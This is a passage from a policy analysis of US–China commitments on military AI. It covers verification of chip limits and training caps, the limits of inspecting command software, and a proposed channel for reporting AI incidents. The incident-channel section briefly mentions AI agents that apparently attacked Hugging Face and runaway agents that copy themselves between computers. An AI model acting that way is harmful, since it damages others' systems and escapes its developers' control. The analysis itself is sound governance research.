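Supporters first point out that rules on state use apply where the danger is. At a forum before the nuclear ban conference, speakers warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). A limit on chips or training runs would not give the president in the example any more time, but a rule about what must happen between a warning and an attack might give him ten more minutes.

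Rules on use also let both countries keep their technology. Neither would have to hand over a chip, cancel a training run or open a laboratory to inspectors. The intelligence rule does take time to follow, and an interference rule could make an agency give up access that it spent years gaining. But a government can adopt either rule without accepting that it will fall behind in AI, and fear of falling behind has blocked agreement on nearly everything else.

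A less familiar argument, and in some ways a better one, is that a rule would make it easier for officials to argue for caution. Most decisions about military AI are small, such as whether a contract requires an off switch or whether a program may send warnings without a person reading them, and the people making them are usually under pressure to go faster. An officer who objects on his own judgement looks timid, but if he can point to a commitment by his president, he is only following orders. This could matter even more in the PLA, where open criticism is risky.

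This works only if the rule reaches those officials in a form they can use. A contracting officer can put "the system must show the operator the original image" in a contract, but "humans should be involved" is too vague to serve as a requirement. Until the two governments put the November pledge into specific terms, nobody in either army can cite it to refuse anything.

### The case against

Critics reply that governments agree only to forbid what they never meant to do. The record partly supports them. Washington and Beijing gave up nothing by accepting the launch rule, and neither supported the UN text that went further into nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also finds that rivalry and uneven commitments limit that text. The objection is weaker against the warning and intelligence rules, because armies do want faster warnings and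 may remove people from the process to get them, but the two governments are also least likely to sign those rules.

A second complaint is that a use rule constrains the more open state more. The United States publishes its directive, Congress rewrites it in public, and journalists and courts examine what the Pentagon does with AI. China has no public counterpart to the directive. If both countries promised human approval of every strike, an American breach would probably leak, while a Chinese one might never become public.

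The imbalance hurts the United States only where the agreement is stricter than American practice, or if Washington later wants to loosen that practice. If American forces already keep people in a decision by their own policy, Washington gives up nothing by accepting the same rule in return for a Chinese promise, even one worth little. But the directive is now under revision, so the Pentagon has an obvious reason to avoid committing itself to current practice.

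The most serious doubt is whether any of these rules would hold under pressure. In 1930 the United States accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety. The rule was easy to follow in peacetime, but it would have been a serious handicap in war. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Poison gas is a more hopeful example. Britain and Germany both held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other to retaliate with gas.

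The launch rule resembles the ban on gas, since neither side would gain much by breaking it. In a fast war of drones and ships, the operations rule looks more like the rule on submarines. An army that waits for approvals could lose to one that doesn't, and removing the approval step may take only a change in software settings. The operations rule is unlikely to last long once American and Chinese forces are fighting.

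But the Taiwan example ended before most of the shooting had started. The two countries were at peace until 02:18, and the American officers only had to interpret a message. A rule is easier to follow at that stage, particularly if crews have practised the slower procedure and the software doesn't offer a faster one. A rule that held for those eighteen minutes would have been worth having, even if it collapsed in the first week of a war.

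## Which commitments could each side check?

If Washington and Beijing had both adopted the intelligence rule before the hypothetical crisis in the Taiwan Strait, neither would have known whether the other's analysts were reading the messages. Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November pledge. Verification, which means checking that another party keeps a commitment, is feasible for very large data centres because they are visible to satellites. It is nearly impossible for an individual officer's use of AI. But some rules of behaviour need no inspectors, because the country affected by a breach would notice it without help.

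### Why states refuse inspectors

A government that is complying with an arms agreement may still refuse inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating can also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting side in a war. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had concealed his weapons, but that office also guarded his life, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Washington took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

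Negotiators have avoided this trade-off in two ways. Sometimes they limited things that a rival could count from outside, such as the battleships of the 1920s, which took years to build in open shipyards. At other times they designed inspections that revealed very little. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without exposing technical details of the permitted ones.

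Coe and Vaynman also give a condition for a deal that holds without any inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side's spies or satellites notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that the cheater would lose, G is the gain from successful cheating, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future payoffs.

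Suppose S is 10 and G is 50, leaving out the cost and the discount. A secret battleship might have a 5 percent chance (λ) of being ready within the period and a 50 percent chance of discovery before then. The left side is (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) × 10 = 5.25 and the right side is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so cheating isn't worthwhile. With software that works as soon as someone installs it, λ is 1. The left side is then 10 and the right side is 50, so cheating is worthwhile however good the spies are, because they have no time to notice it.

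The gain from cheating, G, matters as much as the speed. If G were only 8, the deal would hold even for software. A government gains little by letting a machine decide on nuclear war, so the launch rule could last without verification. But the model assumes that a rival learns immediately when cheating has succeeded, and a rival might never learn that a command post had changed its software. In that case, only rules that neither side much wants to break will hold.

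### Chips, training runs and command software

According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a technology is harder to control when outsiders can't easily tell its military version from its civilian one, and when armies and economies use it widely. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two versions look alike, and when the technology is widely used, a close look reveals secrets about many other things. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, so states could accept inspectors at their reactors. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone", where arms control almost always fails.

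Satellites moved into the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When Washington and Moscow discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. They are right about command software, but less so about chips and large training runs. An H100 in a hospital is identical to one in an army headquarters, but a limit on the total number of chips, or on the size of any training run, doesn't require anyone to tell the two apart. Applying their theory to chips does stretch it a little, because their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors.

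Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have made limits on mechanized armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been absurdly disruptive. A cap on training runs works on the same principle but is less disruptive, since it restricts a few very large projects and leaves most computers alone.

### Tracking chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the most practical recent guide to tracking chips. It presents methods designed to help Washington enforce its own export rules, but suggests that they could later serve an international agreement.

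The first step would be a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and authorized location. Without one, inspectors couldn't tell whether any chips were missing from a building. The US Commerce Department has no such central registry today. Starting one for new chips would be fairly easy, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Adding the millions of chips already in use would be much harder.

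A location check can then confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China.

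Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia says it is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for Nvidia. But the check doesn't work while a chip is in a crate. Inspectors also have to allow for slow networks, and a smuggler with an unusually fast cable could exploit that allowance. Anyone who took over one of the servers could fake the result.

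Congress may soon require location checks on exported AI chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require these checks, into the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law.

A simpler method would have the Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If smugglers had taken 10 percent of a large shipment, a random request for 50 chips would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If they had taken 1 percent, the chance would be only about 40 percent. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls.

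Inspectors already visit data centres, but they can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly filled a facility with fake servers that didn't work, put the right serial numbers on them, and had a conspirator pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector can detect such fakes by switching the machines on and checking the chips' signatures.

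These methods let Washington check Chinese and Malaysian buyers. An agreement binding both countries would also have to let Beijing check American data centres, and Beijing would have little reason to trust location servers run by Nvidia. Washington would have the same problem with chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, but say their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

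### Finding data centres

To check a pace limit, each side would have to find the other's data centres, including undeclared ones. A large data centre can be recognized in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 H100 chips uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants that look unusually large for the building. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The coolers for 1,000 H100s resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

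Electricity records can help if the other government shares them, but a steady 10-megawatt load could also be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them. The figure relies on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may well do better. If a government is trying to hide a site, outsiders might miss even 100,000 H100s, though hiding that many would be difficult.

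Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at 10^24 operations, and other proposals at 10^25 or 10^27. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, which gives these times for a hidden site to reach each cap:

| Hidden site | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
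| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 12 days | 4 months | 30 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

Real training runs would take two or three times as long, because chips rarely run at full speed. Even so, a container of chips could break MIRI's cap within a year, and no satellite would detect it. Breaking the highest cap in the same time would require a site a thousand times larger. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to check a high cap but nearly useless for a low one.

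Better algorithms will make violations harder to detect, since they let a smaller site train an equally dangerous model. A cheater could also spread one training run over many small sites. Counting chips at the factory would help track new ones, but not those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

### Checking what a data centre does

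Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, proposes first excluding computers too small for a large training run and then checking the rest. The check could work as follows:

1. The operator declares every large training run.
2. During each run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals, along with the code and the data.
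3. An inspector picks one interval at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats that part of the training. The result should match the next saved copy.
4. Power meters and devices on the network cables measure how much work the data centre did in total. If it did 100 units of work and the declared runs add up to 60, the operator has to explain the other 40.

The trusted computer would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor. It would have to let the inspector check whether the records were true without handing over the model, which may be the company's most valuable asset.

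Nobody has yet built a verification system that would work between rivals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in the technical layers, but cheaters will probably be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. States could use the human layers much sooner, although nobody knows how well those would work against a state determined to cheat.

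Later research has filled in parts of this plan but has not completed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record an AI cluster's traffic for inspectors to check later, but the design is so far only schematic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), states could start physical inspections of data centres now. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

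Whistleblowing is probably the easiest check to add. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). Beijing seems very unlikely to pay Chinese engineers to report a secret government project to Washington, so whistleblowing would work better against companies than against states.

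### Why nobody can inspect a command post

A rule on state use is open to a much simpler kind of cheating. Suppose an army's targeting program has a setting that requires an officer to approve each strike. A technician could switch it off in a minute, add a timer so that the program fires unless someone objects within ten seconds, or replace the model with another one. None of these changes requires a factory or would show up in satellite images, and the technician could restore the old setting before an inspector arrived.

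Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program and check later that nobody had altered that copy. This would not prove that the army had no second program on another server, and a command post may need only one server. Most methods for checking data centres would not help here, because Baker and colleagues designed theirs for thousands of chips running for months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning AI models' inputs and outputs. It concludes that this would give high confidence only if inspectors covered nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes so few chips.

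Neither army would open its software to inspectors. A Chinese inspector who saw the list of data sources that feed the US military's Maven program would learn a great deal about what American sensors can detect. If he learned how the program recognizes a missile launcher, he would also know how to disguise one. An American inspector in a Chinese command post would learn the same kind of thing. Command software presents the same problem as Saddam Hussein's palaces did, because the places an inspector most needs to see hold the most damaging secrets.

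An independent inspector would face the same suspicion of having been recruited by an enemy. Even complete access would not show him the most important fact, which is whether an analyst read anything before clicking "approve". A log can record only the click and its time.

In a 2015 agreement, the US and Chinese governments each promised not to steal trade secrets online with the intent of giving their own companies an advantage. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the promise unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise about human involvement is just as hard to enforce, because it also depends on what a person is thinking.

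### Partial substitutes

The two governments could still learn something about each other's use of AI without opening any software.

Publishing doctrine is the easiest step. Chinese officers can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to learn what to expect, and critics can cite it when practice differs, although it doesn't prove that American units follow it. Even a short Chinese equivalent specifying which decisions require a person would be useful, particularly if the PLA taught it to its officers, because intelligence agencies could then compare the text with training manuals.

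Specialists could also compare how they test military AI. They might discuss how to measure false alarms, or how to check whether a model gives the same advice twice, without showing each other any programs. Neither side would learn what the other had installed, but the discussions could still prevent accidents, because each army could use better tests without sharing the results.

Joint exercises would show a little more. In a tabletop exercise, American and Chinese officers could respond to an invented false alarm and explain what they would check before telling their leaders. Both sides would presumably send their most careful officers, so an exercise would be weak evidence of what a tired crew would do. But the officers would learn what the other side is likely to ask in a real crisis, and whom to call.

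After an accident, a government could explain what its software had reported and who had approved the response. Recorded data can make such an explanation credible. American investigators used the USS Vincennes' recordings to establish that the airliner it shot down had been climbing, though the crew had reported it descending. A government could falsify its records, but they would have to match whatever the other side's radars had recorded. The Senate's draft rule requiring weapons to record how they choose targets would make honest explanations easier.

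Spying fills some of the remaining gaps. An agent, an intercepted message or a defector might reveal that an army had removed an approval step, and public contracts already show some of what the PLA wants to buy. However, a government that catches a violation this way often can't say so without exposing its source. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust an agreement than for enforcing it in public.

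### What the navies could see

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for such encounters. Ships could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. A ship following another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.

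The agreement did not provide for inspectors. A captain could see a gun turning towards him, and his crew could photograph it. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés and met every year, usually with little publicity, to review how the rules were working. A navy that kept breaking the rules could expect the other to do the same.

Visibility did not prevent every breach. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Both governments knew what had happened, though they argued about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

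Observers can see AI in this way only through its effects. If a Chinese drone boat passes 50 metres from an American destroyer, the destroyer's captain can measure the distance, but he can't see whether an officer steered the boat, a program steered it under supervision, or a program steered it alone. If the boat still follows the destroyer after the American crew has jammed the boat's radio link, software is probably steering. If 80 drones all turn within a fraction of a second, no one is flying them individually. But a person may have approved the whole manoeuvre an hour earlier, and a rule on human involvement might allow that.

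Negotiators can get around the problem by writing rules about visible acts. A rule such as "No unmanned vessel will come within 500 metres of the other side's warships" is easy to check, regardless of who or what was steering. The two countries could add such distances to their 2014 understanding on encounters between ships and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe likewise recommend managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. They admit that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That is tolerable when a drone boat comes too close, but not when a missile strikes.

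The interference rule, which would keep AI out of nuclear command networks, falls between these cases. A country may detect an intrusion into its network, but detection may take months, and the country may not be able to tell who was responsible. It may also prefer to watch the intruder without revealing what it has found.

### What an incident channel needs

A promise to report AI incidents is easier to check than most commitments, because some incidents reach the other country. If China found a runaway American AI agent in a hospital network and had received no warning, it would have good reason to ask whether the US government didn't know about the agent or chose not to report it.

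To avoid the first possibility, each country needs to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, as the consultant Paul Triolo has urged. The companies would have to report before they were sure of the cause. OpenAI says it needed about a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents had probably carried it out. An agent that copies itself between computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

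Armies and intelligence agencies would need a separate duty to report, since a rule for companies would not cover them. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House version of the US defence bill, passed in July, would create a programme to track AI incidents across the Defense Department. Its reports would stay inside the American government, so someone would still have to decide which ones to share with Beijing.

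That decision requires a threshold. If it is too low, the channel will fill with trivial alerts and people will stop reading them. If it is too high, the warning will come after the hospital has shut down. One workable version would require a warning in any of these cases:

- An AI agent has entered a computer system in the other country without permission.
- A developer has lost control of an agent that could do so.
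- Any AI incident, however small, has affected systems connected to nuclear weapons.

The first message could be short, covering what happened, when it began and whether the sender believes it was an accident. Technical details that help the other side stop the agent could follow within hours, and a fuller explanation within days. This split would also limit how much sensitive information a government had to release while still investigating.

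The channel also needs staff. Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They would need to be on duty day and night, understand both languages, know enough to judge whether a report made sense, and have permission to answer. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the PLA did not connect the call. Regular test messages, which operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged, would at least show that the line was staffed.

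### What it costs to be deceived

A commitment that nobody can check may still be worth having if cheating would do little harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could secretly break the intelligence rule 90 percent of the time, doing 1 point of harm to the United States, and a training cap 10 percent of the time, doing 50 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.9 points for the intelligence rule and 5 for the cap, although the cap is far easier to verify. Cheating on the cap does more harm because an American company that stops training while a Chinese one secretly continues could lose its lead for good, whereas an American analyst who reads the evidence makes fewer mistakes even if her Chinese counterpart doesn't read it.

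An unverified rule on how states use AI can also be dangerous if one side believes it. If Washington assumed that a Chinese officer had approved every strike, it would take an attack launched by faulty software as deliberate. Both governments should therefore plan as if the other's pledge of human control might fail.

| Commitment | What the other side can observe | What remains hidden | Cost of being deceived |
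|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Registered chips, replies to location checks, inspected sites | Smuggled chips | Moderate: China advances faster than Washington expects |
| Training cap of 10^27 operations | Most large data centres | A well-hidden site, or a run spread over many small ones | Very high: the cheater alone has a far more capable model |
| Training cap of 10^24 operations | Declared sites | A container of chips | High, and small breaches could be common |
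| Launch rule: no AI decides on nuclear use | Published doctrine | Whether a system could launch automatically | Low for military advantage, catastrophic if such a system fails |
| Warning rule: people check AI reports of a nuclear attack | Radars and satellites | Whether one AI interprets the data from both | High if the unchecked side acts on a false alarm |
| Operations rule: a commander approves major operations | The attack itself | Whether a person approved it, and how carefully | Low in peacetime, high in a fast war |
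| Intelligence rule: an analyst reads the evidence | Almost nothing | What the analyst read | Usually low: the honest side loses some minutes |
| Interference rule: no AI in nuclear command networks | Intrusions that the victim finds | Undiscovered intrusions, and often who sent them | Very high: an enemy inside nuclear communications |
| Minimum distances for unmanned ships and aircraft | Nearly every breach | Whether a person or software was steering | Low: the other side can protest or respond the same day |
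| Reporting of AI incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks | Incidents that stay inside the other country | Moderate: lost time to prepare |

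## Can the two sides discuss use while they fight over chips?

Washington and Beijing could verify few promises about military AI, so they would have to take the rest partly on trust, and the dispute over chips has left little trust between them. Their leaders have still discussed military use during the dispute, in Lima and, if Bessent's account is right, in Shenzhen. Officials have found it harder, because their talks have to last for years and Beijing has several times suspended talks on one subject in protest over another.

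### Separate, trade or wait

Several American specialists want to keep chips out of the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would exclude export controls entirely. They reject any exchange of concessions, such as Washington allowing China more powerful chips in return for Beijing restraining its open models. Instead, each government would explain how it handles a given risk and remain free to do as it likes. They borrow the idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who calls it "parallel" action.

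In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer (2026) argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He thinks a narrow conversation about extreme risks has a better chance now because Chinese researchers have begun to study them. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for such risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's.

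Bessent also separates military use from competition. He told CNBC that agreeing that no major military operation should start without a human has "nothing to do with competition," according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is a fair description of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a poor one of a fast war between drones and ships, where waiting for approval could put a country at a disadvantage.

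The think-tank proposals help less with military use than they seem to. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the chip dispute from disrupting talks about hackers, pathogens and testing. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments should not even aim for shared norms. The proposals' reasons for leaving chips out would apply equally to talks about military use, but they give no reason to think military use would be as easy to discuss as the other topics.

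Chinese commentators are more inclined to treat safety talks and export controls as one dispute. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control" and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is Beijing's usual complaint about export controls.

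This suspicion is understandable, since the US Treasury both leads the dialogue and directed the November chip rule. It also leads naturally to a demand for a trade. A Chinese official might say that Washington can show it cares about safety, and isn't trying to hold China back, by easing the controls. Singer writes that the foreign policy experts China sent to Geneva in 2024 wanted the controls lifted. More named American writers oppose the trade than defend it, and Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, also opposes it.

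The remaining position is to settle the chip dispute first. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, would tighten the controls and negotiate limits on AI once the American lead has grown. He too would keep chips off the agenda, and MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". In the Chinese version, Washington would ease its restrictions before serious talks could start. Sun and Zhang come close to this when they describe the restrictions as the issue that keeps stalling the dialogue. Either way, serious talks might never start, because Washington keeps changing its chip policy and the two governments would never agree that the dispute was settled.

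McGuire also doubts that any arrangement would achieve much. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. A written rule on military decisions, confirmed by both governments, would show that he is too pessimistic, but the one reported so far is unwritten, and only Bessent has described it.

In Congress, opinion on the talks does not follow party lines. After the May summit, Semafor quoted James Lankford, a Republican senator who supported a dialogue and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department official, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and feared that it would steal intellectual property. His worry is reasonable for talks about testing, since an expert who explains how to test a model may reveal how it works, but discussing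 a rule about who approves a missile strike would reveal much less.

### What earlier disputes did to talks

On 17 July 2024 China said it would "hold off" on a new round of arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales, worth about $1 billion in total, that Washington had approved since the two sides last met on arms control in November 2023. The largest was $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The Chinese foreign ministry said responsibility "fully lies with the US", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking the two subjects "undermines strategic stability".

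This is a bad precedent for discussing use separately from chips. Both countries had an interest in talking about nuclear risk, but the talks stopped over Taiwan. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suspects that Beijing had other reasons too, partly because earlier official and unofficial talks had been disappointing. If he is right, Taiwan was partly an excuse, and Beijing gave up the talks because it expected little from them. An AI dialogue in which officials exchange views without deciding anything might be dropped for the same reason.

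Xi agreed to the Lima statement four months after the suspension, which shows that Beijing could accept a rule on use while refusing regular talks.

Kimmel, the former diplomat, describes other political crises that ended or damaged US–China talks. The cases below are drawn from his account of 2022 and from the later disputes over chips and Taiwan.

| Dispute | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks |
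| American chip rule, October 2023 | A month later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, December 2023 to June 2024 | China suspended arms control talks in July, but agreed to the Lima statement in November |
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Trump and Xi met three days later |

In these cases, talks ended over Taiwan but not over chips. This may be because Beijing wants to talk about chips and would lose the chance to complain if it walked out. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Geneva is a partial exception, because the chip dispute probably helped prevent a second round there. Still, an American arms package for Taiwan may endanger the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists Taiwan among the subjects on which the new Congress could press the administration.

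November 2026 offers the closest test of whether the two sides can keep chips and military use separate. In a video call on 6 November, He Lifeng's side expressed "serious concern" over recent American trade restrictions, and both sides agreed to keep using the trade talks to manage their differences, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department filed its new chip rule six days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

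China objected to the rule but did not cancel the meeting, so a chip dispute need not stop the leaders from discussing military AI. The dispute may still have had an effect. Xi was hosting an international summit and wanted to protect the tariff truce, so cancelling would have hurt him far more than skipping a session between officials. He may have responded to the rule by keeping the military pledge out of any written text. There is no public evidence that he did, and Beijing's language on human control had been just as general in September, before the rule existed.

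Kimmel offers some evidence on which subjects the two sides can discuss despite such tension. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. A second group, six experts from unofficial talks on AI safety, was more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide. It suggests that people who have dealt with Chinese negotiators think nuclear risk is easier to discuss than most of the technical topics that think tanks prefer.

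### Finance officials and military promises

He, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, led the September talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of an account of trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying follow-up work would stay within the trade talks. Six days before the round planned for 27 November, the two sides were still working out who would attend.

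A wider group of officials attended the Shenzhen summit. Using the broadcast of the meeting, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty named Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Greer, Stephen Miller of the White House and the American ambassador on the US side, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, He, and Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party official, on the Chinese side. The list may be incomplete, but it includes no defence minister, general or head of an intelligence agency. Trump and Xi command their armed forces, so they could make a military promise without any of those people, but somebody else would have to turn it into orders.

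To do that, Bessent and He would need to know which operations count as major, what an officer sees on the screen before approving a strike, and where a delay would get soldiers killed. A finance ministry doesn't know these things, and the Pentagon is unlikely to accept answers it didn't help work out. The two men would most likely agree on a sentence so general that neither army would have to change anything.

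With intelligence agencies absent from the talks, Bessent could mislead He without knowing it. If China found an AI agent in one of its military networks, Bessent could sincerely assure He that the American government had nothing to do with it, and be wrong. Beijing would then have reason to doubt his next assurance, even if it was true.

Finance officials also make it harder to keep chips out of the talks. If He Lifeng asked for something in return for a promise about Chinese targeting software, Bessent could most easily offer lower tariffs or looser chip rules, because he handles both. Kimmel advised the governments to leave export controls to their economic channels. They have since put the AI dialogue in an economic channel too, so Bessent and He can discuss both subjects in the same meeting.

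The trade channel tends to survive disputes, which is a great advantage. China cut off high-level military contacts in 2022 and agreed to restore them only 15 months later. In November 2026, trade officials kept talking even while the Chinese side was protesting. Defence officials would know much more about the subject, but Beijing would probably be quicker to suspend talks with them. But the trade channel is safe only as long as both governments want the trade talks.

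The two sides might be able to add a few military officers to the existing dialogue, but both would have to do it. In Geneva, the White House's Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the meeting's drift into politics and trade. American officers sent to discuss false alarms would have the same problem if China sent tariff negotiators.

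Some members of Congress would prefer direct talks between the armed forces. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, led a delegation that met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Beijing in September 2025. The delegation called for military dialogue, and Smith said the two countries were "still talking past each other", according to The Irish Times' *'We're still talking past each other'* (2025).

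### Could chips buy a rule on use?

Washington already allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but China has ordered few. Bessent said in November that the H200 would remain the limit. In the same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the family of chips that includes the H200 to China, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). Permission to buy more H200s would therefore be a weak offer. Washington would probably have to offer newer chips, or let Chinese companies rent more of them abroad.

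Both countries could in principle gain if the United States sold China newer chips in return for a commitment on military AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commitment is worth 30 points to the United States if China keeps it, and that selling the chips does the United States 20 points of harm. For China, the chips are worth 25 points if the sales continue, and making the commitment is a loss of 10. If each side fully trusted the other, the United States would gain a net 10 points and China 15.

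Now suppose Washington thinks China is only 50 percent likely to keep its word. It expects to get 15 points for giving up 20, so it refuses. If Beijing thinks the sales are only 30 percent likely to continue, it expects to get 7.5 points for giving up 10, so it refuses too. With these numbers, both would accept only if Washington were more than 67 percent confident that the other side would follow through and Beijing more than 40 percent.

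Negotiators often deal with distrust by making concessions in stages. Washington could ship some chips every month and stop if China broke the agreement. That works only if Washington would notice a breach, and it probably wouldn't notice a changed setting in targeting software. Staged shipments would work much better for a visible commitment, such as keeping unmanned boats away from American warships.

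Washington has other reasons to refuse. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). Newer chips would make that more likely. They would also help Chinese companies train models that the PLA could adopt, so a deal meant to restrain China's military AI would also improve it.

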